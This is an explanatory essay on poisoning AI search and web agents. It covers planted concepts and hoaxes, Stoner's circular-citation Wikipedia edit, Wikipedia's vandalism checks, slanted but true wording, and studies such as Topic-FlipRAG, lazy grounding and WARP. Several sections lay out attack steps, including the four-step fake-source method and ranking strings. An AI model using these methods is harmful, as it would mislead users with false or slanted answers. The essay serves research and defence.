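Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided health, finance, politics and public safety. They also asked about the Cactus Gravity Protocol by name, which few people would do unless they had already heard of it. An attacker who invents a name therefore has to get people to search for it. Targeting questions people already ask avoids this problem, but usually means competing with other pages.

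The study had no control topics that the researchers asked about but never posted on. This matters little for the made-up concept, because it appeared nowhere else and the products gave no specific information about it beforehand. It matters more for the debate about programmers, where the researchers had to identify their influence from citations and distinctive planted details. As Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* points out, the paper also does not specify which Google product "Google AI" refers to, so that part of the test would be hard to repeat.

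Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes an earlier hoax that did involve health. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania in 2024. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review. The papers contained references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* that any careful reader would have noticed. Within weeks, Gemini, ChatGPT and other chatbots were discussing the condition as if it were real. That speed suggests they found the papers through search, though the account doesn't establish how they found them.

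When the journal Nature later checked, ChatGPT's answer was that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days afterwards its answer was that bixonimania was real. Because answers can change this quickly, a single check is weak evidence of whether a planted claim still works. Gizmodo's finding that Germain's title had disappeared should be treated with caution for the same reason.

### Google's response

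Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR. Even if that is accurate, questions that lead to data voids could make up much of the remaining 1%.

On 15 May 2026, Google amended the opening of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) quotes the reason given in Google's changelog, "to make it clear that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search", and notes that the change introduced no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that use spam tactics to get into AI answers.

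The policy's wording clearly covers attempts to promote a company through planted pages, but enforcing it is harder. Search engines have long experience with link farms and keyword stuffing, which may help explain why traditional black-hat attacks did so badly on AI search. A single well-written article on an ordinary publishing site has few of those warning signs. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't bind the companies behind ChatGPT, Perplexity or Doubao.

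Germain's test and the Fudan experiments took place before the clarification, so they can't show whether it has made a difference. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers of all ten products. Six providers, including those behind ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would consider the recommendations in future work. The researchers expect their exact rates to change as the products do.

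### False claims that nobody planted

An agent can pick up a false claim even when no one is trying to deceive it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, the SEO specialist whose tip led to Germain's test, describes asking Perplexity in 2025 for the latest news about SEO and AI search. The answer described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that had never taken place. Ray was suspicious at once because Google had not named its core updates for years and already used the name "Perspectives" for a search feature.

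Perplexity cited posts from two blogs run by SEO agencies, and Ray judged both posts to be AI-generated. The story had spread to several other websites. When she wrote her article in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still explaining how the update had changed search rankings. With further questioning, she could get a model to answer correctly that the update had never happened.

Ray's working theory is that a language model invents a detail in one article, automated sites copy it, and more sites copy them. An agent that searches for the subject then finds several pages that seem to confirm one another, even though some were copied from others. This is called circular citation. Ray has not traced the copying from site to site, but the theory would explain why comparing sources did not help. A data void could also have contributed, since Google had no reason to publish a page about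 an update it had not made.

A single page is sometimes enough to get a false claim into an AI answer. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, describes an AI Overview that in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishing platforms and auditors look for near-identical posts on several sites and for accounts that suddenly change subject, but an old joke on a website would show neither sign.

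## An invented championship on Wikipedia, and the checks it passed

The story of Google's imaginary "Perspective" update probably spread by accident. Ron Stoner, a security engineer, set up a circular citation on purpose, using a website he controlled and a Wikipedia article that anyone could edit.

Stoner chose 6 Nimmt!, a real card game from 1994 that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered a domain named after the game for about $12 and published a press release there, written by a language model, about his invented victory over players from more than twenty countries in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release. The whole job took about twenty minutes. When he asked chatbots who the world champion was, several leading models gave his name, and his account includes three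 screenshots.

Stoner says the paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until he published his account in late April 2026. It was gone within minutes of that. The Register (2026) emphasized the models in its headline, *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language models*. But the paragraph had also lasted more than a year on a site where many volunteers and several automated systems look for bad edits.

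### One source that looks like two

The method gives an unsupported claim the appearance of confirmation in four steps:

1. Stoner publishes the claim on his own new website. Nobody else has reported it.
2. He repeats it on Wikipedia and cites his website. The claim now also appears in an established article that search engines already know.
3. Someone asks an AI product about the championship. Its search can return both pages and, since the topic is a data void, little else.
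4. The model finds that the pages agree and that one cites the other, and it may treat this as corroboration.

Suppose one in ten pages about obscure games is wrong. If two pages were independent, both would be wrong only one time in a hundred, so their agreement would be good evidence. If one copies the other, both are wrong one time in ten, and the second page adds no evidence. An agent that counts sources without checking where each got its information will therefore be too confident.

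In Stoner's test, Wikipedia cited his website, but his website didn't cite Wikipedia. Citations can become circular when an outside writer repeats a claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites that writer to support it. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) mentions an invented Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, whom at least one nonfiction book listed as real before the hoax came to light in March 2015. An editor who found the book could have cited it in good faith.

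### What the test leaves open

This is one person's account of one false claim. Stoner doesn't report how many times he asked, or whether any model expressed doubt. He also phrased his question as if there were a champion to name.

He didn't test the website and the Wikipedia paragraph separately either, so we can't tell how much the paragraph contributed. In the Hacker News discussion under SEJeff's post *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that nobody needs to vandalise Wikipedia to get this result. In September 2024 he had named a whale in Half Moon Bay "Teresa T" using only a blog post and a YouTube caption. He says any model with search would repeat the name for a few weeks. But Willison's blog was already well established, and Wikipedia may help more when the attacker's site is new.

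It's also unclear whether the models found the claim by searching. Stoner wanted to test retrieval, but he doesn't say when he asked his questions. If he asked them in 2026, some of the models could have learned the claim in training, from a copy of Wikipedia made after his edit. He warns that future models could learn it this way. Asking the same question with search switched off would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

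It is easier to verify that the edit survived than to verify what the chatbots answered, because Wikipedia normally keeps a public history of every article. The edit's survival is also more surprising than the chatbots' answers. The speed of the removal suggests that the claim was easy to reject once somebody looked at it closely.

### How Wikipedia checks an edit

Wikipedia has several layers of checks, some of which apply only to certain pages or language editions. Stoner doesn't report which checks were applied to his paragraph.

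| Check | When it acts | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Page protection | Usually before an edit goes live | Whether the account has the standing that the page requires |
| Edit filters | Before the software saves the edit | Patterns in the edit, often combined with the account's age and record |
| Link blacklists | Before the software saves the edit | Web addresses that editors have listed as spam |
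| ClueBot NG | Shortly after the edit | A neural network's score for likely vandalism |
| Revert-risk models | After the edit | The edit's content and metadata |
| Patrolling of recent changes | Whenever a volunteer reviews the edit | Human judgement, often helped by software scores |
| Watchlists | When someone following the page sees the change | Human judgement and knowledge of the subject |

Wikipedia mainly protects pages that have attracted vandalism or disputes, and articles about card games rarely attract either. Volunteers write edit filters and compile blacklists in response to abuse they have seen or expect. These checks have no single error rate, because each filter is a separate rule that may block an edit, warn the editor or only mark the edit for review.

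ClueBot NG is a program that undoes the edits it scores as most likely to be vandalism. Its operators set the share of good edits it may wrongly undo, and a higher share lets it catch more vandalism. According to Wikipedia's trial page *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the program removed over 50% of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. If 50 out of 1,000 edits were vandalism, these rates would mean that ClueBot NG wrongly undid two or three of the 950 good edits and left up to 25 of the bad ones in place. The trial took place sixteen years ago, so these figures are only a rough guide to the program's performance today.

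According to the same page, most of the good edits the program wrongly removed were of poor quality in some way and shared traits with vandalism. The program was responding to the usual traits of vandalism, and a tidy paragraph with a footnote may have none of them even if it is entirely false.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has developed newer models that estimate how likely other editors are to revert (undo) an edit. According to the draft model card for one of them, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, the model uses an edit's content and metadata to find changes that might be reverted, whether or not the editor meant well. Because the model predicts how editors will react, a plausible falsehood that past editors failed to notice gives it no evidence that similar edits are risky.

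The model is independent of language because building a separate one for each of Wikipedia's more than 250 editions does not scale well, according to *CRS*, a Foundation task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Another Phabricator task, *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, asked for help bringing revert-risk scores to editions without the older models for spotting damaging or bad-faith edits. The scores can help patrollers decide what to look at first, and they can also trigger automatic reversals. Wikimedia Design describes a tool of this kind whose team let each community choose its own settings. A community that sets a low threshold will catch more damage but also undo more good edits.

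In a review of earlier research, *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) notes that anti-vandalism bots discourage newcomers by undoing honest contributions that look suspicious. It also describes a more cautious method, in which a bot queues suspect edits and a human editor decides whether to revert them. If the bot doesn't queue a false edit, an editor may never review it.

Most of the automated checks evaluate the form of an edit or the editor's record. To find out whether Stoner had won a championship, somebody had to open his source, notice it was his own announcement, and look for independent reports. Editors are supposed to do this under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, but the software doesn't do it for them.

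Human patrollers also miss false content. Kumar and colleagues studied hoax articles, which are whole articles about people, places or events that never existed. They found that the trusted volunteers who check new articles on English Wikipedia reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. Among the hoaxes whose patrol records the researchers used, patrollers flagged 12,901 and missed 2,692, or about 17%. That is a minimum, because the data exclude hoaxes that nobody has discovered. This review covers only new articles, not paragraphs added to existing ones, like Stoner's.

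Ordinary readers are easier to fool. The researchers showed people 320 pairs of articles, each with one hoax and one real article, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A classifier scored 86% on the same pairs by also using information such as the creator's editing history and how often other Wikipedia articles had mentioned the subject. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%. This was expected, because they had matched the hoaxes with real articles that looked similar, but it shows that a polished appearance is weak evidence that an article is true.

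The classifier would still have been hard to use to judge articles automatically. In a related test on equal numbers of hoaxes and real articles, it was 92% accurate, but hoaxes are much rarer on Wikipedia. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier were wrong 8% of the time on both hoaxes and real articles, it would flag about 87 real articles for every hoax it found. It could give editors a useful list to investigate, and the researchers used it that way. One article it flagged, about an invented popcorn entrepreneur, had survived for 6 years and 11 months before an editor confirmed the hoax and deleted it.

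### How long false content lasts

Kumar and colleagues examined 21,218 hoax articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had found and deleted. They measured how long the hoaxes survived, from when a patroller checked the article to when somebody flagged it as a hoax.

| Time after patrol | Flagged by then | Not yet flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% |
| 1 day | 92% | 8% |
| 1 week | 94% | 6% |
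| 1 month | 96% | 4% |
| 1 year | About 99% | About 1% |

Nearly all of the early detection happened during patrol, and detection was slow after that. In the table, 8% of hoaxes were still there after a day and 4% after a month, so a hoax that had survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month. It had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving.

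The typical repair time is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will find. If editors removed 99 of 100 hoaxes after an hour and the last one after five years, the median survival time would be one hour and the average about 18 days. The five-year hoax would account for 99.8% of all the time that false articles were online. If all the hoaxes were equally easy to find, an agent that came across one at a random moment would almost certainly have found the old one.

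Some hoaxes last partly because few people read them. The 1,175 hoaxes that survived for at least a week had a median of three views a day. Real articles created on the same days had a median of 3.5, so such low readership is common. If one reader in 1,000 checked the sources and reported a problem, a hoax with three views a day would go unreported for about eleven months, compared with about eight hours for one with 3,000 views a day.

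Readership can't fully explain how long hoaxes survive. If every reader had the same chance of spotting a hoax, hoaxes would tend to collect about the same total number of views before being caught. Kumar and colleagues found instead that the longest-lived hoaxes had collected more views in total. Survival time was also fairly weakly correlated with views per day (−0.23). Some hoaxes were more convincing than others, and 24 of them collected over 10,000 views each. One about a fictitious "Bicholim conflict" held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years, until editors exposed it in 2012.

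For claims like Stoner's, these survival times are probably too short, because the study includes only hoaxes that somebody eventually discovered. It also leaves out false statements inside otherwise accurate articles, such as the claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler was suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Kumar and colleagues explain that these are hard to study because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as a hoax. Established articles may have people watching them, and new articles usually don't, but a small addition is easier to overlook than a whole new page. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

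The study is also ten years old. Language models have since made plausible text easy to produce, while Wikipedia has gained better tools for finding suspicious edits, so the distribution may have changed in either direction. Web agents could also weaken human checking, because if people read an agent's answer instead of the article behind it, fewer people will see the article's mistakes and correct them.

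### A decade of invented Russian history

One editor kept a much larger deception going on Chinese Wikipedia for about a decade. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes the editor, known as Zhemao, as a woman who created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more. She began in 2010 with false stories about a Qing dynasty official and turned to Russian history in 2012. She wrote several million words, mixing real people and places with invented wars, nobles and engineers.

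A fantasy novelist called Yifan discovered the hoax in 2022 while looking for ideas. He had become interested in a medieval silver mine at Kashin, supposedly worked by 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen. Kashin is a real Russian town, but the mine never existed. Yifan noticed that Russian Wikipedia's articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones, or missing. A footnote on medieval mining methods cited a paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century.

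The footnote may explain how the articles survived, because editors commonly looked for sources and signs of plagiarism, but few compared Zhemao's text with the obscure foreign works she cited. She claimed to be a scholar of Russian history but later admitted that she had only a high-school education. In early 2022, another editor gave her an award for her work. Editors also gave one of her articles featured status, a mark of quality, and versions of it appeared on the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias.

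Her network gave readers the same false reassurance as Stoner's two pages, on a much larger scale. She used at least four accounts to make one another look credible, and many of the articles filled gaps in her earlier inventions. A reader who compared several Chinese articles about the mine and its wars would have found a consistent history, because one person had written it. Comparing language editions worked better in this case, although the translated article shows that editions are not always independent.

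Editors banned the accounts, deleted most of the articles and undid her changes to others, but kept a few entries that other contributors had improved. They warned in a notice that some affected pages might remain and that false information could have spread to other platforms. Even after editors correct a claim on Wikipedia, an agent's search may therefore still return an outside page that copied it. Stoner doesn't report whether the chatbots stopped calling him champion after his paragraph disappeared.

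Zhemao wrote her articles before ChatGPT existed and said she wrote them to learn about history, so this was not an attack on AI search. Her case shows how long invented material can last when few readers know the subject or can check the sources, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

### New rules on machine-written text

Wikipedia's recent rule changes have mostly targeted text written by language models, which is now much quicker to produce than to check. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a policy that lets them nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion. Under a guideline that followed on 24 November, quoted by Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to create new articles "from scratch". The guideline did not cover text added to existing articles.

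The German-language edition went further in February 2026. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, almost two-thirds of voters supported a general ban on machine-written articles, with exceptions for uses such as translation and finding errors. English Wikipedia adopted its own broader rule on 20 March. Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The rule prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content, so it also covers additions to existing pages. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that many editors had regarded the November version as a placeholder.

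The English rule has two exceptions, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. The translation exception could let errors spread between editions, as one of Zhemao's articles did, unless the translator also checks the sources.

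Enforcing the rule takes editors' time, which was already scarce. According to Wikipedia's page on large language models, volunteers review new content, which is often time-consuming. Editors also can't be sure that a text is machine-written, since some people naturally write in a similar style. The ban may still help indirectly, because editors who can reject obvious machine-written text without checking every sentence have more time to review other changes.

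Checking citations addresses the problem more directly. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, has spot-checked participants' work for invented references. That can expose a source that a language model made up, but Stoner and Zhemao both cited sources that existed. Zhemao's mining paper did not support her text, but a reviewer would have had to read it to find that out. Stoner's press release did support his paragraph, so a reviewer would have had to question who had published it.

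The new rule might not have applied to Stoner's edit. It governs how editors produce article text, and although Stoner says a language model wrote the press release, he doesn't say whether one wrote the Wikipedia paragraph. The paragraph relied on a website he had set up himself, so Wikipedia's existing requirements for reliable sources gave editors grounds to remove it.

A ban on machine-written prose also does not prevent undisclosed promotion, because a company can still pay someone to write a promotional paragraph by hand. Since 2014, Wikimedia's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but the ban does not reveal the employer of an editor who doesn't comply.

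Stoner suggests that Wikipedia look for additions whose only source is a website registered at about the same time as the edit. Software could flag these for a human to examine. Some would be legitimate, since new organisations and events often have new websites, and Stoner hasn't tested how many false alarms the check would produce. But the check would have flagged his own paragraph before he confessed.

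## Slanted wording without false statements

Stoner's championship never took place, so anyone who looked for an independent report and found none had good grounds to delete the claim. Checking sources is much less likely to expose an editor who rewrites true statements to sound kinder or harsher, because every sentence can have a reliable source. Any dispute will be about which facts belong in the article and which words are fair.

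### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Automated fact-checking usually starts by splitting a text into short claims that make sense on their own. The program then looks for evidence about each claim, either in a trusted collection or on the web, and a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unproven. The text's score is often the share of claims that pass:

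factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

This suits a statement like Stoner's, which is a single claim with no independent evidence behind it. It is much less suited to the following case. Suppose an invented company, Halden, has recalled a kettle, and an encyclopedia describes the recall like this:

> In March 2024, Halden recalled 12,000 kettles because their handles could come loose. Fourteen owners had reported the fault, and two of them had suffered burns. The safety regulator criticised Halden for waiting five weeks after the first injury but did not fine it. Halden offered refunds.

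Someone working for the company changes it to this:

> Halden stood by its customers in March 2024, offering refunds on 12,000 kettles in a recall over handles that could come loose. Only 14 owners had reported the fault, fewer than one for every 800 kettles. The safety regulator did not fine the company.

| Fact | Neutral version | Slanted version |
|---|---|---|
| Halden recalled 12,000 kettles in March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
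| The handles could come loose | Yes | Yes |
| Fourteen owners reported the fault | Yes | Yes |
| Two owners suffered burns | Yes | No |
| Halden waited five weeks after the first injury | Yes | No |
| The regulator criticised the wait | Yes | No |
| The regulator did not fine Halden | Yes | Yes |
| Halden offered refunds | Yes | Yes |

Every factual claim in the slanted version is true, including the sum about 800 kettles, so both versions score 100%. A checker would probably skip "stood by its customers" because no evidence could settle that opinion. If the checker counted it as an unsupported claim, the score would fall to six out of seven, but the company could delete the phrase and keep most of the benefit.

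The first version describes a slow response to a product that hurt people, while the second reads like an account of good customer service. Most of the difference comes from the three missing facts, which a checker can't evaluate because they aren't in the text it splits into claims. The second version also moves the refunds from the end to the beginning, and a program that judges each claim separately ignores the order of the claims. The word "only" and the comparison with 12,000 kettles make 14 complaints seem trivial without changing the number.

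To catch omissions, a checker would also need to measure the share of important facts that the text includes. The slanted version includes five of the eight facts listed in the table. But someone has to choose those facts first, and Halden's press office would presumably want to include the figure of one in 800 and leave out the regulator's criticism. On Wikipedia, software could instead compare the old and new versions of an article and report that three sourced facts had disappeared. A person would still have to decide whether this removal was fair, because editors often remove sourced facts for good reasons. ClueBot NG and the revert-risk models offer little help with that decision, since a polite, well-sourced rewording looks much like an ordinary improvement.

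### Wikipedia's neutrality rule

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy addresses this problem. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main instructions. Editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent opposing views are. More broadly, the policy requires an article to cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources.

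"Stood by its customers" clearly breaks the rule, because it states an opinion as fact. The missing criticism is harder to judge, because an editor has to read the coverage to know whether newspapers covered it widely. If they did, leaving it out misrepresents the sources.

Editors enforce the policy by rewriting or undoing biased passages. They can also mark an article's neutrality as disputed to ask other editors to fix it. These disputes can last a long time. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a study of the article on clean coal technology, which found 39 distinct facts and 142 rewrites of them over three years, so much of the work on the article was about wording. They also quote the scholar Joseph Reagle, who describes neutrality on Wikipedia as a process more than an end result.

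The process depends on people who disagree reading the same article. An article about clean coal attracts such readers, but one about a kettle manufacturer may have no regular readers outside the company.

### How well models detected and corrected biased wording

A language model could in principle read every edit, including those to articles that few people follow. In a paper first released in July 2024, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium applied the neutrality rule. These models are now old, so the results aren't reliable estimates for current models.

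The test sentences came from an existing collection of Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019 that editors said they had made for neutrality. The collection pairs each biased sentence with the editor's replacement. The researchers drew 300 sentences, half biased and half replacements, and asked the models to identify the biased ones. They varied the instructions from a minimal definition of neutrality to the full policy, with or without ten examples of editors' decisions.

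Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the full policy and no examples, was right 63% of the time according to the results table (64% in the abstract). For each model, the differences between instructions were small enough to be due to chance, so giving the models the rule did not measurably help them apply it.

The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral Medium leaned towards calling them neutral. All of them seemed to rely on conspicuous words. They tended to catch a sentence that praised a novel's "brilliant demonstration" of a theme, but they also wrongly flagged one that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

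Across all the models, accuracy was 63% on the biased sentences and 53% on the neutral ones. If 50 of every 1,000 edits were slanted, a filter with these rates would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 447 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the neutral test sentences were repaired versions of biased ones, which made them harder to classify than a typical edit. People find the task difficult too. In an earlier study cited by Ashkinaze and colleagues, crowd workers identified the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time.

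The collection also covers only biased language, so a model with a perfect score might still miss that Halden's press office removed the mention of burns. Detecting that omission requires information from outside the sentence.

GPT-4 did better at correcting bias that a human had already found. Ashkinaze and colleagues had it rewrite 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions, then compared the words it removed with those the editors had removed. On average, GPT-4 made 79% of the editors' removals (recall), but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs (precision).

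Excluding common words such as "the", editors removed an average of 2.4 words and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. In the simpler of the two prompting methods, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

The precision measure treats the editor's version as correct, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean bad editing. In a separate test, 147 crowd workers compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' without knowing who had written them, and chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. The original wording in one example was that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything more favourable to the clinic, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

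However, somebody has to check that the words added by the extra changes are accurate, and some of the changes were no improvement. An editor had deleted the word "noted" from a description of a photographer, but one GPT-4 version replaced it with a longer phrase that was just as biased. A developer who had a model neutralise every page before an agent read it would risk introducing such changes. The model also couldn't restore a fact that the page left out unless it looked elsewhere.

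### True evidence for the wrong question

A page can mislead an agent even when everything on it is true and the tone is neutral. In an example from *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent is asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. It finds an accurate page about the film that was mistakenly announced first and gives that film as its answer. The Duke University team calls this error lazy grounding.

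To measure it, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, XBench, GAIA, BrowseComp+ and HLE. For each question, GPT-5.4 wrote a close variant with a different answer, and the researchers added documents that answered the variant correctly. They then put the original question to agents built on three models, three times with the added documents and three times without. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

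| Model | XBench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | −17.3 | −8.7 | −7.7 | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.3 | −5.7 | −9.7 | −6.4 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.3 | −5.3 | +9.3 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

The average drop across all 12 combinations is 5.9 points, but two models lost nearly nine points and one barely changed overall. Gemini's average depends heavily on BrowseComp+, where the added documents seem to have given it useful clues.

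The gap may be partly due to how often each model opens the documents it finds. In a closer look at 100 XBench questions, snippets from the added documents appeared in the search results every time for both Tongyi and Gemini. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in two.

On XBench, Tongyi gave the variant's answer in 27.0% of runs with the added documents. That rate includes any runs in which it would have made the same mistake without them, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. The documents could also mislead an agent that did not copy their answer. In one run, Tongyi recognised that 325.8 was a molecular weight rather than the catalogue number it needed, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong number.

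When the team told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and work out what each piece of evidence supported, it gave the variant's answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%. Its accuracy with the added documents barely changed, rising from 52.0% to 53.7%.

The researchers never published their documents on the web, to avoid contaminating the benchmarks. For three of the four benchmarks, they mixed the documents with real Google results and ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query. That ranking doesn't take links or reputation into account, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would encounter such documents on the open web.

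The Duke team suggests, without testing it, that a company could exploit the same weakness with accurate pages that closely match a shopper's question but describe a product that fails one of the shopper's requirements. Since the team's documents weren't slanted, the experiment is evidence that a truth check can't fully protect an agent, and only indirect evidence about tone.

### Shifting an answer from for to against

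Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing slant in *Topic-FlipRAG*. They aimed to change which side a model's answers favoured on contested questions, such as whether people should become vegetarian. They point out that fact-checking is a poor defence here because answering such questions requires weighing several views.

They built a closed document store from ProCon.org, a website that collects pro and con arguments on more than 80 topics. GPT-4o wrote questions that users might ask about each topic. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them using the three passages the retriever ranked highest.

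The attack promoted passages that already argued for the attacker's side. For each topic, Gong and colleagues took the five least relevant of these passages and had a language model add points likely to come up in the questions. The model kept each passage's stance and changed no more than about a fifth of the text. Gong and colleagues then added a short string of words to each passage to improve its ranking.

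Another model scored each answer as 0 (opposed), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supportive). With the attack, scores moved by about 0.49 on average. They moved by about 0.24 even without it, because the models don't answer contested questions the same way every time. The attack therefore added about 0.25, roughly equivalent to moving one answer in four by one step, such as from neutral to supportive. The measure ignores direction, so moves away from the attacker's side also count.

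Much of that effect came from ranking. In a further test, the full attack added 0.37 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen. Without the ranking string, the rewritten passages added 0.10 and 0.15. These smaller figures don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the rewriting also helped the passages rank, raising the attacker's side from 43% to 51% of the top three results. The full attack raised it to 70%.

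The edited passages may have contained false statements. Gong and colleagues checked how closely the passages resembled the originals, but they don't report checking whether the added statements were true.

An earlier attack by much of the same team, *FlippedRAG* (2025), also worked by getting more documents from one side into the top three search results. This resembles omission, but across a whole set of results. Each passage may state one side's case fairly, but the model receives little from the other side.

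The slant appeared to influence readers' opinions. Gong and colleagues had 27 students use a clean question-answering system and another 27 use a poisoned one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for vegetarianism was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the poisoned group. On space colonisation, where the attack aimed to lower support, the averages were 0.76 and 0.59. With so few students and only two topics, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

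### A London firm's paid edits

Companies and governments already pay people to adjust the wording of Wikipedia articles. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, Portland Communications hired middlemen to edit articles for clients that included Qatar. The Bureau based its January 2026 report on accounts from six former employees involved in some of the work and on its analysis of the edits. Portland and Qatar did not respond to its questions.

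Qatar had faced severe criticism over the deaths of migrant workers building stadiums for the 2022 World Cup. The former employees said Qatar had asked Portland to edit its Wikipedia page so that readers wouldn't see the damaging material straight away. As in the kettle example, the Bureau found that editors had added caveats to negative press coverage or buried it under more favourable material. Some edits also obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

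Another client was AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA's performance. It quotes the Bureau's finding that one person controlled a network of 26 accounts, which Wikipedia eventually banned on suspicion of paid editing. Editors reversed the AGRA changes after the violations came to light.

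Wikipedia's suspicions therefore concerned who was behind the accounts. Former employees revealed the link to Portland's clients, which the text of the edits could not show. The Bureau's newsletters don't date individual edits, so they don't show how long the favourable wording stayed up.

Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that small, incremental changes tend to last longer. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he adds that such edits make a narrative seem credible because people hardly notice them. His opinion is informed and fits what happened, but he gives no data on how long small edits last compared with large ones.

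The case also shows that Wikipedia has obstacles to this kind of editing. In *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism responded to Elon Musk, who had endorsed a post claiming that its investigation exposed Wikipedia as corrupt. The Bureau said the story had shown how difficult it is for rule-breakers to make paid edits. Portland used middlemen because it had been caught before, and one former employee recalled that the question was how to continue without getting caught. The Bureau's title is about misinformation, however, and moving a true statement further down the page may be considerably easier than getting a false one past Wikipedia's editors.

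Moving criticism down the page could matter even more when the reader is an agent, because an agent that receives only a snippet or an extract may never get the criticism that a person scrolling through the whole article would see.

That is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here changed the tone of a Wikipedia article or a GitHub page and then checked whether the change affected an agent's answer. The Duke team tested true documents that answered a different question, Gong and colleagues changed ranking and wording together in a closed store, and the Bureau investigated the edits without testing how agents responded to them.

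Researchers could test whether slanted wording affects an agent's answers without editing the live site. They could save a copy of an article, write neutral and slanted versions that both contain only true statements, and give an agent one or the other among otherwise identical search results. Raters who didn't know which version the agent had read would score its answers. Each version would need many runs, since the scores in Gong and colleagues' experiment moved by 0.24 even without an attack.

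## How one comment on a popular page steered deep-research agents

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech inserted a sentence advertising an invented restaurant, app or service into the search results that an agent received, then checked whether the agent's report named the invention. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). An outsider would carry it out by adding a short comment to a popular page. The attack depends on agents retrieving that page for many different questions.

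### Different questions, the same pages

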